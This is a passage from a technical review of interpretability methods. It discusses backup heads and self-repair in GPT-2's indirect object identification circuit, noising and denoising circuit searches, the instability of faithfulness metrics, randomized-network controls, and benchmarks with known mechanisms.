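| Only the second active | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Both active | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Noising one head | 1 falls to 0 | No change | 2.5 falls to 1.5 or 1 |
| Denoising one head | No change | 0 rises to 1 | 0 rises to 1 or 1.5 |

Noising starts from a clean run and corrupts one head, so it detects AND and ADDER gates. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one head, so it detects OR and ADDER gates.

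Most software for finding circuits uses noising, but the result on an OR gate depends on how the software searches. ACDC tests the edges one by one and permanently removes those that make little difference. It removes the first of the gate's two edges because the output doesn't change, then keeps the second because it is now necessary, so the search order determines which edge is in the circuit. Edge Pruning, which learns which edges to keep while penalizing their number, also keeps one, and its starting values determine which. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates each edge's effect from a gradient while all the other edges stay active, so it misses both.

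### The indirect object identification circuit

The best-known example of redundancy in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The team measured the *logit difference*, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

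Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven classes. The main path has three steps:

1. *Duplicate token heads* attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name is repeated.
2. *S-inhibition heads* carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it reduces attention to "John", the subject.
3. *Name mover heads* attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

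The second step acts on the queries of the name movers, so an attribution that holds attention patterns fixed would miss it. Previous token heads and induction heads also help to detect the repetition. Two *negative name movers* lower the logit of the name they attend to. The team speculated that this helps to limit the model's confidence when it is wrong.

To check that they had found every name mover, the researchers replaced the outputs of all three with their averages over sentences containing unrelated names. They expected the behaviour to break, but the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads now supplied the answer, and the team called the eight strongest of them *backup name movers*. Four of these already behaved much like name movers in the intact model.

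This discovery led the team to define circuit completeness as a criterion. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit. A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). It is complete if the two also stay close when we remove the same heads from both, so the incompleteness score

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every subset K of the circuit. In the OR example, a circuit with only the first head matches the model perfectly. But if K is that head, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the model's stays at 1, and the score is 1.

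The IOI circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference. Testing its completeness fully would require checking about 67 million subsets of heads, so Wang and colleagues sampled them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave low incompleteness scores, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is clearly incomplete.

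The team also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, while the larger circuit's was off by 0.46. The simpler circuit would therefore rank higher on faithfulness alone.

### What an ablation measures when other heads respond

Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate even in models trained without dropout.

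*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair in Pythia-1B by comparing each head's direct effect on a logit with the change in that logit after ablating the head. It used the tokens on which each head had its largest direct effects. For many heads in later layers, the rest of the model partly compensated for the ablation.

Self-repair can happen without a backup. Suppose a head adds 3 to the correct logit, and a later head responds by subtracting 1, for a total of 2. Removing the first head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 2 instead of 3. If a backup also rises from 0 to 1.5, the logit falls by only 0.5. The direct effect is then 3 and the total effect is 0.5. The ablation measures the total effect correctly, but this doesn't mean the head normally adds only 0.5.

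Both kinds of response may occur in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair after name-mover ablation to the two negative heads. These heads were already suppressing the correct name before the ablation, and they suppressed it less afterward.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this, through components that already oppose the signal before anyone removes it. They call such a component a *counterweight*. In four language models, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the model's preference when it judged whether a statement was true or false. Instead of only removing this signal, they varied its strength λ from 1 (normal) through 0 (no signal) to −1 (the value for the opposite answer), and measured the contribution of each later component r:

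$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A backup that switches on should contribute nothing new until the signal is weak enough, and then its contribution should rise. The team instead found that contributions changed approximately linearly with the signal. Of 81 later components, 52 were counterweights (γ below zero), 16 reinforced the signal, and 13 had no reliable slope. The team chose these components because their weights promote or suppress words about truth, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

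The same analysis shows why ablation is hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. The midpoint, 3, doesn't distinguish the two statements, so it corresponds to λ = 0. Setting the neuron to zero corresponds to λ = −3, which pushes the signal far past its value on the false statement instead of only removing it. Other components then respond to the push as well as to the missing signal.

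On the IOI task, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test fit the straight-line rule, and all seven were counterweights. This is good evidence that some apparent backups are active all along, but three heads did not fit, and most of the evidence comes from one task with a one-word answer. Self-repair may also be why Kamath and colleagues had to steer so many heads to stop a model from repeating "Sally".

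If we already know the main heads, we can look for backup heads by removing the main ones first. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) scores every other head by how much its importance grows after this removal. Ordinary single ablation distinguished the eight IOI backups from the rest only slightly better than chance (AUC 0.60), while the new score reached an AUC of 0.94.

### Combining noising and denoising

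Testing every combination of edges would find all the redundant routes, but the number of combinations doubles with each added edge. Chen, Zhu and colleagues instead run both noising and denoising. In ACDC, for example, they add the effects of an edge under the two procedures and keep the edge if the sum exceeds a threshold. This at most doubles the running time.

It also lets them sort the edges by gate type. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to ADDER gates. To check the sorting, the team removed edges from pairs in GPT-2 small and measured the remaining effect on the output using KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of predictions differ). For OR gates, the effect was 0.28 with both edges present, 0.27 with either one and zero with neither. For AND gates, it was 0.50 with both and at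 most 0.04 with only one.

The OR gates in the IOI circuit nearly always joined heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. AND gates usually joined heads with different functions.

To score completeness, the researchers removed the whole circuit from the model and measured how well the rest performed. Lower accuracy is better because it means less of the relevant computation remains outside the circuit. The table gives accuracy on the IOI task after removing circuits of 1,000 edges.

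| Search method | Noising | Denoising | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| EAP | 0.39 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Edge Pruning | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Most of the gain comes from denoising. But circuits from denoising alone were much less faithful, because they lacked parts of the AND gates, while circuits from noising and denoising combined were about as faithful as those from noising alone. Combining the two also made the results more repeatable. With Edge Pruning, two circuits from different random seeds differed by about 90 fewer edges on average.

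The sorting assumes that noising and denoising should find equal numbers of edges. If one list is much longer, ADDER edges that appear only in that list get the wrong label. The team tested this assumption and found that the best ratio was between 1.03 and 1.12 to 1, so equal numbers are a reasonable approximation.

A more serious limitation is that the method can mislabel or miss other kinds of gates. Changing one input of an XOR gate changes the output from either starting point, so the method would label it an ADDER. Testing single edges would entirely miss a gate that needs any two of three inputs, because the output stays the same whether one input is corrupted in the clean run or restored in the corrupted run.

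A circuit can also get a good completeness score without being able to do the task. If it contains only one of the two inputs to an AND gate, removing the circuit disables the gate, so the score is as good as if both inputs were included. Chen, Zhu and colleagues chose this score because Wang and colleagues' criterion gave unstable results that depended on which subsets they sampled. The original criterion is harder to compute, but it is closer to what we want to know.

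### Several circuits for one task

Redundancy also means that a search can return different circuits for the same task. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, who listed every candidate circuit in very small networks, where this is feasible. They found that several circuits usually reproduce the same behaviour and that a single circuit can have several interpretations.

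In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternatives in GPT-2 by penalizing the reuse of edges from circuits they had already found. Two of the resulting IOI circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Each predicted the correct name every time with all other edges set to zero, although they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across both. Twenty runs produced circuits with an average accuracy of 99.6% and only 11 edges in common.

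Removing the first of these two circuits leaves 93% of the second in place, along with most of the rest of the model, but accuracy falls to 46%, about the level of guessing. The circuits therefore do not act simply as two inputs to an OR gate, and the few edges they share may matter a great deal. The 11 shared edges alone were over 90% accurate, and three of them alone were 86.7% accurate.

The three edges run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of one attention head, and from that head to the output. The head is one of the negative name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. No edge feeds its queries or keys, so it presumably spreads its attention over the whole sentence. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head would suppress "John" more. If this explanation is right, the tiny circuit, unlike the full model, gets the answer without detecting the repetition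 or moving a name.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The gate that needs two of three inputs behaves the same way, and removing edges one at a time does not reveal this pattern. The result is puzzling because the edges form a chain, so removing any one of them should already break it. The drop in accuracy after a second edge is removed must involve other routes.

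The number of circuits that pass also depends on the standard. With Edge Pruning, circuits that only had to choose the right name overlapped by as little as 6%. When they had to match the model's predictions for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34%.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* suggests a milder interpretation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task of copying a word from earlier in a random sequence. They tested five levels of word frequency and ran the extraction three times at each level, with different words each time. In the largest model, as few as 21% of the edges appeared in all three runs, yet the circuits performed equally well on each other's test data. In every model except the smallest, keeping only the edges common to all five frequency levels lost some performance, but using the edges found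 at three or more levels recovered at least 99% of that loss.

The researchers conclude that the circuits are different samples of one mechanism. They recommend extracting several circuits and keeping the edges that appear in most of them, which raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. However, they treated each head as a unit in their tests, so they could have missed differences between features inside a head. Chen, Jin and colleagues deliberately looked for circuits with little in common, while Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much ordinary searches vary.

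On either interpretation, a circuit can pass a faithfulness test and still be incomplete. Keeping only the edges that most runs share removes noise, but it can discard one of two interchangeable routes if the search picks different routes in different runs. Keeping every edge found in any run avoids this, but Chen, Jin and colleagues' twenty circuits together contain 7,382 edges, about 23% of the model, and some of them may do nothing in normal operation. A more defensible claim is that a circuit is sufficient under a stated ablation and still matches the model after a stated set of removals.

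## Do faithfulness tests detect what was left out?

A faithfulness test changes something and compares the effect with what the explanation predicts. Researchers can change the input, the parts of a network outside a circuit, one internal feature or the network's weights. Each kind of test holds other things fixed, so an explanation can pass it and still leave out a pathway the model uses.

### Deleting and inserting inputs

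The usual test for input attributions replaces inputs with a reference value, such as black for the pixels of a photograph, in the order of their scores. Let T_q be the highest-ranked fraction q of the inputs, B_q the lowest-ranked fraction q, and x∖S the input after replacing the set S. If φ is the probability of the class the model originally predicted, the two scores are averages over several fractions:

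$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \phi(x \setminus T_q), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} \phi(x \setminus B_q).$$

A good ranking has a low deletion score, because the probability falls quickly when the most important inputs are removed first. It also has a high insertion score, because a few top-ranked inputs are enough to restore the prediction. Passing shows that the highly ranked inputs control the output along this sequence of masked inputs.

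The deletion and insertion scores depend only on how an attribution rule ranks the inputs. In the earlier example, the attention head's output is 3. Removing the value first takes the output to 0, and restoring the value first brings it back to 2. All five attribution rules rank the value above the attention score, so they get the same deletion and insertion scores, even the rule that holds the attention weights fixed and gives the attention score no credit.

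The same thing happens with real data. In *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026), three methods spread credit differently across the features of a model of mobile phone prices, but they ranked the features identically and all scored 0.980 on a deletion test. (This version of the test measures how much the prediction changes, so higher is better.) Deleting the features in random order scored 0.666, so a high score means little without that comparison.

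Some tests also use the sizes of the attributions. They remove random sets of inputs and correlate each set's total attribution with the change in the output:

$$\operatorname{corr}_S\Bigl(\sum_{i \in S} a_i,\; f(x) - f(x \setminus S)\Bigr).$$

This doesn't help with the attention head. Removing the value, the attention score or both lowers the output by 3, 1 and 3. With fixed attention weights, the attributions for these sets are 3, 0 and 3, so their correlation with the drops in output is 1. Integrated gradients gets only 0.98, even though it credits the attention score. Correlation ignores constant shifts and changes of scale, so it can fail to detect that a component received no credit.

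In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) applied a correlation test of this kind to 13 attribution methods and eight image models, and found that it did little to distinguish the methods. The methods that did best on convolutional networks, the older type of image model, did not reliably do best on transformers.

Deletion and insertion can also disagree sharply. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) compared 16 methods on two image classifiers and two sets of photographs. Integrated gradients had the worst insertion score in all four settings, but the best deletion score in three of them and the second best in the fourth. This may be because its highest-ranked pixels are scattered. Blacking out scattered pixels can stop a classifier from recognizing an object, but those pixels alone on a black background don't show the object.

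### Masked inputs can activate other routes

A half-masked photograph is unlike the images a classifier learned from, so the classifier's response may reveal little about how it processes the full image. The choice of replacement can also favour one attribution method over another. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) evaluates attributions for a classifier that reads genetic variants. Resetting variants one at a time treats them as independent, which favours methods that make the same assumption. Moving each altered genotype to the nearest one in the data avoids unrealistic combinations but favours the paper's proposed method. The paper reports both tests and relies on the first, which is biased against its own method.

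Another response is to add a different kind of test, as *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) does for classifiers of very large images. It reports each attribution's deletion score and how well the attribution locates the relevant region. It also uses much smaller deletion steps at the start, because the evidence may occupy less than 0.01% of the image and would otherwise disappear in the first step.

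Even if the prediction recovers as expected, the network may have produced it in a different way. Zhang and McMillan call this *pathway rerouting*. To demonstrate it, they built Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), which searches directly for masks that raise the predicted class's score. EQO optimizes five nested masks that keep between 10% and 90% of the image, then averages them to rank the pixels.

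EQO had the highest insertion scores in the study, but its maps were fragmented and noisy. The researchers then ran it on an all-black image, trying to produce each of 999 categories in turn. It succeeded for between 92.8% and 99.5% of the categories on five of the six networks, and for all of them on the sixth. The black image contains no evidence for any category, so the masking process must have created patterns that the classifiers responded to.

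To test whether a score depends on the original pathway, Zhang and McMillan use four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the original image and record the probability of its prediction.
2. In the last block of features, set one channel at a time to zero (a channel responds to one kind of pattern across the image). Choose the channel that lowers the probability most at each step, and stop when the probability has halved.
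3. Repeat the insertion test with all the chosen channels set to zero.
4. Divide the new insertion score by the original one:

$$\rho = \frac{A_{-S}}{A}.$$

A ρ near 1 means the attribution's score hardly depends on the channels behind the original prediction. Removing the same number of random channels gave a ρ of about 0.995 for every method, so damage to the network alone does not explain a low ρ.

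The remedy, *ClipGrad*, changes how EQO searches for masks. If a unit's activation is 2 on the original image and 2.5 on the masked one, the strictest version, value matching, blocks updates that would raise the activation further but allows those that would lower it. A looser version only stops units that were inactive on the original image from becoming more active. The table gives results for the VGG16 classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

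| Method | Insertion score | ρ | Black-image success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing method on insertion | 0.487 | 0.418 | Not tested |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 94.7% |
| EQO with value matching | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.1% |
| EQO with the looser rule | 0.566 | 0.423 | 0.1% |
| EQO with a one-sided rule | 0.557 | 0.424 | 95.2% |

With value matching, EQO kept a small advantage in insertion and no longer showed signs of rerouting. One check isn't enough, because the one-sided rule had a normal-looking ρ but still produced almost any category from a black image. On a second classifier, ResNet50, EQO had a ρ of 0.822, compared with 0.382–0.458 for the other methods.

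These results prove that an attribution can get an excellent insertion score through the wrong pathway. They don't show that ordinary methods often do so, because EQO optimizes the score directly and the ordinary methods had much lower values of ρ. There was also some sign of the problem in the deletion scores, where EQO was among the worst in every setting.

The measure ρ depends on which channels the search selects, and a search that removes one channel at a time could overlook two channels that can substitute for each other. On a vision transformer, where the researchers masked image patches instead of channels, ρ was 0.453 for the exploit, EQO, and 0.467 for an ordinary method, AttnLRP, so it did not separate the two. Zhang and McMillan use ρ to rank methods and do not set a threshold for calling an attribution faithful.

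### Ablating everything outside a circuit

For internal circuits, the standard test keeps the circuit and corrupts the rest of the model. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, define it using pairs of prompts, such as "The keys on the cabinet" and "The key on the cabinet". They run the model on the first (clean) prompt, but give each component v the input

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} \bigl(i_e\,z_u + (1-i_e)\,z'_u\bigr),$$

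where i_e is 1 if the edge e from u to v belongs to the circuit and 0 if it does not. z_u is u's output in the current run, and z′_u is its output on the corrupted prompt. If m is the circuit's performance and b and b′ are the full model's performance on the clean and corrupted prompts, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m-b'}{b-b'}.$$

Suppose the metric is the probability of a plural verb minus that of a singular one. If the model scores 0.6 on the clean prompt and −0.4 on the corrupted one, a circuit that scores 0.45 has a faithfulness of (0.45 + 0.4)/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.85. Hanna and colleagues aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the model's edges.

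A circuit that passes the test is sufficient for the task when everything outside it behaves as it would on the corrupted prompt. But those outside components still carry any information the two prompts share. Both prompts call for a verb, so components that predict a verb can still contribute from outside the circuit. The test also cannot detect that a circuit is missing an idle backup, as the OR gates in the previous section showed.

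GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so testing each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead estimates every edge's effect on the loss L from one gradient on the clean prompt s:

$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L(s).$$

Like other estimates from a single gradient, this one fails where the loss is flat. Hanna and colleagues therefore developed EAP-IG, which borrows from integrated gradients and averages the gradient at m points between the corrupted and clean inputs:

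$$(z'_u - z_u)^{\top}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\right).$$

Here z and z′ without subscripts are the token embeddings of the two prompts. Five points were enough in practice. EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, which EAP cannot use because the divergence and its gradient are both zero on the unchanged model.

On six tasks with GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as behaviourally faithful as EAP's, and on many tasks they were more faithful. Both methods selected many of the same components as circuits that researchers had found by direct intervention. Because EAP's circuits were less faithful despite this overlap, Hanna and colleagues conclude that measuring overlap with a reference circuit cannot replace testing faithfulness. Patching every edge individually sometimes outperformed both methods.

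Like integrated gradients, EAP-IG can give credit to both heads in an OR gate. But if a backup is idle on both prompts, its output does not change, so z′_u − z_u is zero and the edge scores zero whatever the gradient. EAP-IG is better than EAP at finding a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, but it does not guarantee that the circuit is complete.

### Six choices behind one faithfulness score

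A circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on how researchers do the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller and colleagues identified six choices that vary between studies:

1. how finely to divide the model into components
2. whether to ablate whole components (nodes) or the connections between them (edges)
3. whether to replace activations with zero, an average or values from another prompt
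4. whether to ablate at every token position or only at specific ones
5. whether to remove information from a clean run or restore it to a corrupted one
6. whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

A later study reexamined the circuit for indirect object identification, whose original faithfulness score of 87% was measured by ablating nodes. The published circuit is a set of edges, however, and ablating the edges outside it gave a score close to 150%, which means the isolated circuit favours the correct name more strongly than the full model does. Scores for individual prompts varied widely, with some above 10,000%.

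The score also depended on how many prompts were used to estimate the average activations. Using more prompts raised it, and using only about four reproduced the original 87%. The method of averaging the results matters too. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Dividing the circuit's total by the model's gives 6/5, or 120%, but averaging the percentages for each prompt (100% and 200%) gives 150%.

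Whether a circuit seems to work can depend on which values replace the activations outside it. For a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, replacing outside activations with values from another prompt instead of averages reduced accuracy to zero. Averages mostly erase information about the athlete, so the model can still be right by chance, while values from another prompt push it towards a particular wrong sport. This doesn't refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, but it does count against Hanna and colleagues' expectation that averages and values from corrupted prompts would give similar results.

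Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts depends on the ablation method. In the name task, zero ablation destroys the signal that a name should come next, so a faithful circuit has to include the components that produce this signal. Ablating with an average over similar sentences preserves the signal. The paper recommends testing a circuit as it was originally described, by ablating edges if the circuit is defined by edges, and only at specific positions if the description includes them. Miller and colleagues also released software that makes edge ablation fast.

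Some later studies report more than one procedure. Chen, Zhu and colleagues combine noising and denoising to cover both directions of ablation. Zhang and McMillan repeated their channel test at three layers of VGG16 with three stopping thresholds, and EQO had the highest ρ all nine times. Ameisen and colleagues, who cite Miller and colleagues' concerns, evaluate sufficiency and mechanistic faithfulness separately. These checks make each result more credible, but scores from different papers remain hard to compare unless the procedures match.

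### Perturbing one feature at a time

An attribution graph claims more than that a set of components is sufficient. It also predicts how a change to one feature will affect others, which researchers can test by ablating a source feature s and measuring the change in a later feature t. Ameisen and colleagues compared

$$B_{t,s} \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{|a_t^{\text{ablated}} - a_t|}{a_t},$$

where B is the influence matrix and a_t is the later feature's normal activation. The rank correlation of 0.72 mentioned earlier is good evidence that influence identifies which features matter to each other. Few pairs had high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

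Some of this agreement was almost guaranteed. The researchers froze the attention patterns during the tests too, so a source feature's direct effect on a target can be calculated linearly from known weights. Ameisen and colleagues therefore say that direct edges are "nearly forced to be confirmed". The tests are more informative about indirect effects. If feature A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A will lower B almost automatically, but C might not respond as the graph predicts.

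Freezing attention also makes the test ignore changes in where heads attend, which are the graph's main omission. In the earlier "Sally" example, changing a previous word lowered a feature's pre-activation from 7.5 to 2.25 by changing where a head attended. If the test holds the attention weight fixed, the pre-activation stays at 7.5 and the graph appears correct.

An indirect prediction about addition succeeded, though imperfectly. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes 36 + 59 with 95. When the team suppressed the feature for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98. This keeps the tens digit, which a separate pathway supplies, and ends in the digit that 9 + 9 would give. But suppressing the feature for 9 produced 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning suggests.

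The earlier comparison of perturbations in the original and replacement models tests the replacement model as a whole instead of single paths. One layer after the perturbation, the cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the normalized squared error was already about 0.4. As errors compounded over further layers, the direction of the changes became less accurate gradually, but their size could become badly wrong, especially with larger transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalization denominators cause this, since normalization would otherwise limit how much a perturbation grows. The graphs are therefore more reliable over short distances, and more reliable about the direction of a later feature's change than about its size.

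Experimenters also choose how strongly to perturb a feature. To change an answer, the team often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal values. In the acronym example, reversing the "say _A" feature had only a minor effect on the answer, while setting it to −5 times its normal value had a clear effect. The researchers think such strong interventions are necessary because the features capture only part of the mechanism. A large change at −5 shows that the feature can influence the answer, but not that it normally contributes much.

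### SHAP scores for sparse autoencoder features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) used single-feature interventions to check a different kind of attribution, SHAP, which is a widely used family of methods based on Shapley values. They took 32,768 sparse autoencoder features from the seventh layer of GPT-2 small and trained two *probes*, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a film review is positive. One probe was linear and the other was a small neural network.

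They used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to attribute each probe's output to the features. They then ablated or steered the features in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

For the neural probe, the three methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.42–0.80 across 116 features. Their scores correlated much more weakly with the size of steering's effects (0.20–0.28), and their correlations with the direction of those effects (−0.16 to −0.03) were too small to distinguish from zero. For the linear probe, the three methods give identical scores by construction. These scores predicted size about as well (0.26) and direction no better. The linear probe's raw weights correlated with direction (0.41) but not reliably with size.

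Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right, because methods with similar assumptions can make the same errors. Some of the mismatch between the SHAP attributions and the effects of the interventions may come from the probes. The interventions changed GPT-2's computation, but SHAP was used to explain the probes, which classified only about three quarters of the reviews correctly. A feature can help a probe recognize a positive review without affecting whether GPT-2 writes "wonderful". The experiment tests the whole procedure, so its failures do not show that SHAP misdescribed the probes.

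Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause that expressed sentiment, attribution identified the changed features with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the only word that expressed sentiment, the AUC was 0.520, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. This is probably because the deletion leaves the relevant features inactive, and attribution mostly credits active features. Ablation has the same weakness, because setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing.

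### Comparison with an untrained network

All the tests so far examine a trained model. Another check is to run the whole analysis on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The researchers deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons, so standard analyses found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions.

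The paper repeats the exercise with a randomly initialized version of the language model BERT. It averages the network's activations for 300 film reviews, and some of the averages correlate with whether a review is positive. A probe trained on the activations also predicts whether a review is positive better than chance. Correcting for multiple comparisons would remove the weak correlations, but the probe might still succeed. Random weights scramble the information in the words without destroying it, so a probe can learn the task on its own. Its accuracy shows that the activations contain information about sentiment, but doesn't show that the network computes or uses sentiment.

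Other researchers have found plausible structure in random networks with saliency maps, sparse autoencoders and circuit searches. The position paper therefore argues that chance is the wrong comparison. If T is the result of an analysis, such as a probe's accuracy, one can repeat the analysis on K random networks and calculate

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{k : T_k \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{1 + K}.$$

If the trained network scores higher than all 19 random networks, p is 1/20, or 0.05. A low p shows that the result depends on training.

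The paper also recommends that researchers state which questions an explanation should answer, report uncertainty, and check whether the available evidence could single out one explanation. It describes comparison with random weights as an easy test to pass and suggests more specific controls, such as reinitializing one block or using a partly trained model. These would help show whether a result comes from the word embeddings, a particular layer or a late stage of training.

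The result of a randomization test also depends on how much of the network is randomized. *Chemical Substructure Representations for Hierarchical Learning in Metal-Organic Frameworks* (2026) tested two networks that predict properties of porous materials. Randomizing only the output layer left one network's attributions almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.901 between old and new scores, while the other network's correlation fell to −0.079. When the whole predictor was randomized, both correlations were below 0.1. Someone who had randomized only the output layer might have concluded that the first network's attributions did not depend on what it had learned.

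A method can pass a control that compares its scores on a trained and a random network, yet omit the same pathway in both. If it freezes attention patterns, it attributes nothing to the QK circuit in either network. The scores will still differ because the networks' OV circuits and MLP layers differ, so the comparison does not reveal the omission.

### Genes that identify tumours

Grundy (2026) shows how much the choice of control can change a conclusion. In *Prediction-to-Pathway Tracing*, Grundy trained a network to distinguish 33 tumour types from the activity of 60,660 genes, with 93.1% accuracy. Gradient times input highlighted several genes that biologists already use to identify tissues. The highlighted genes also had 54 significant associations with known patterns of gene activity, compared with an average of 14.9 for random genes with similar activity levels.

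Attributions from untrained networks also produced significant associations that fitted the tissue, and so did a simple ranking of genes by average activity. Such associations are therefore not strong evidence that the attributions reveal what the network learned. For this reason, Grundy added a deletion test, replacing the ten highest-ranked genes for each tumour type and measuring how far the classifier's margin in favour of the correct type fell.

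| How the genes were ranked | Fall in margin (logits) |
|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, trained network | 29.3 |
| Gradient times input, trained network | 28.6 |
| Attributions from an untrained network | 19.9 |
| Average activity | 17.1 |
| Saliency (the slope alone) | Less than 1 |
| Random genes with similar activity | Less than 1 |

Nearly the whole fall of 28.6 appears to reflect information the attributions take from the trained network when the comparison is with random genes, but only 8.7 of it does when the comparison is with the untrained network. The untrained network's ranking produces about 70% of the fall, probably because gradient times input favours genes with high values, and the most active genes in a tissue often identify that tissue. The remaining difference is still good evidence that the attributions depend on training.

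This is not evidence that the network uses only those ten genes. When Grundy retrained the network from different random starting points, the sets of marker genes had an average Jaccard index (the share of all listed genes that appear in both lists) of 0.23. For two lists of ten genes, that is about four in common. Many genes carry similar information about a tissue, so different networks may rely on different ones, or an attribution may pick out only a few of many redundant genes.

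Negative controls can only show that a method reports pathways that don't exist. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) compared four attribution methods on a negative control, a skin cancer classifier trained on shuffled labels, and found no difference between them. The paper also built positive controls, classifiers whose labels depended on a chosen visual concept. On these, TCAV, an established method for measuring a classifier's sensitivity to a concept, recovered fewer of the chosen concepts than the other methods. A method that misses a real pathway can pass every comparison with a random network, so detecting the omission requires a model already known to contain that pathway.

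## How well do attribution methods recover mechanisms that are already known?

If researchers already know how a network works, they can run an attribution method on it and count what the method finds and misses. In general, though, the more certain they are of the mechanism, the less the network resembles those people use in practice.

### Where known mechanisms come from

Someone who writes a network's weights by hand knows exactly what it computes. The absolute-value and XOR networks described earlier have hand-written weights, but each performs only one small task.

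Tracr is a compiler that turns a program written in RASP, a language for describing transformer computations, into the weights of a transformer that runs the program. The transformer's mechanism is therefore known for certain, but *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) points out that the transformer is unlike a trained one. Most of its weights and activations are zero, it has no superposition, and it uses only a small part of its activations for the task.

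To get more realistic networks, Gupta and colleagues train transformers to implement a chosen circuit. They start from an existing technique, interchange intervention training, which assigns each part of the circuit to a component of the transformer. During training, they replace one part's activation in both the circuit and the transformer with its value on another input, and penalize any difference between the two outputs.

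This still allows unassigned components to affect the output. Suppose the target function is 3x + 2. The assigned component computes it, and two unassigned components add x and −x. The output is always correct, and interventions on the assigned component have the right effect. But if x is 1 and we replace the first unassigned component's activation with its value for x = 5, the output rises by 4. The team's stricter version also penalizes the transformer when an intervention on an unassigned component changes the output.

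InterpBench contains 86 transformers trained in this way, 85 based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit. Their weights are distributed much like those of ordinary transformers, but the models are very small. The IOI model has 24 attention heads, compared with 144 in GPT-2 small.

The guarantee depends on the type of intervention. Replacing a spare component's output with an average had no effect, but setting it to zero sometimes did. Gupta and colleagues accept that the circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. The training also allows a spare component to contribute a constant, which zeroing would remove.

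The last source is an ordinary model whose circuit researchers have worked out by experiment, such as the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

| Source | Certainty about the mechanism | Resemblance to ordinary models |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten weights | Complete | Low |
| Tracr | Complete | Low, with mostly zero weights |
| InterpBench | High for whole heads and MLP layers, under the interventions used in training | Moderate, but small and limited to one task each |
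| Circuits found by experiment | Partial | These are ordinary models |

### A known network without an agreed attribution

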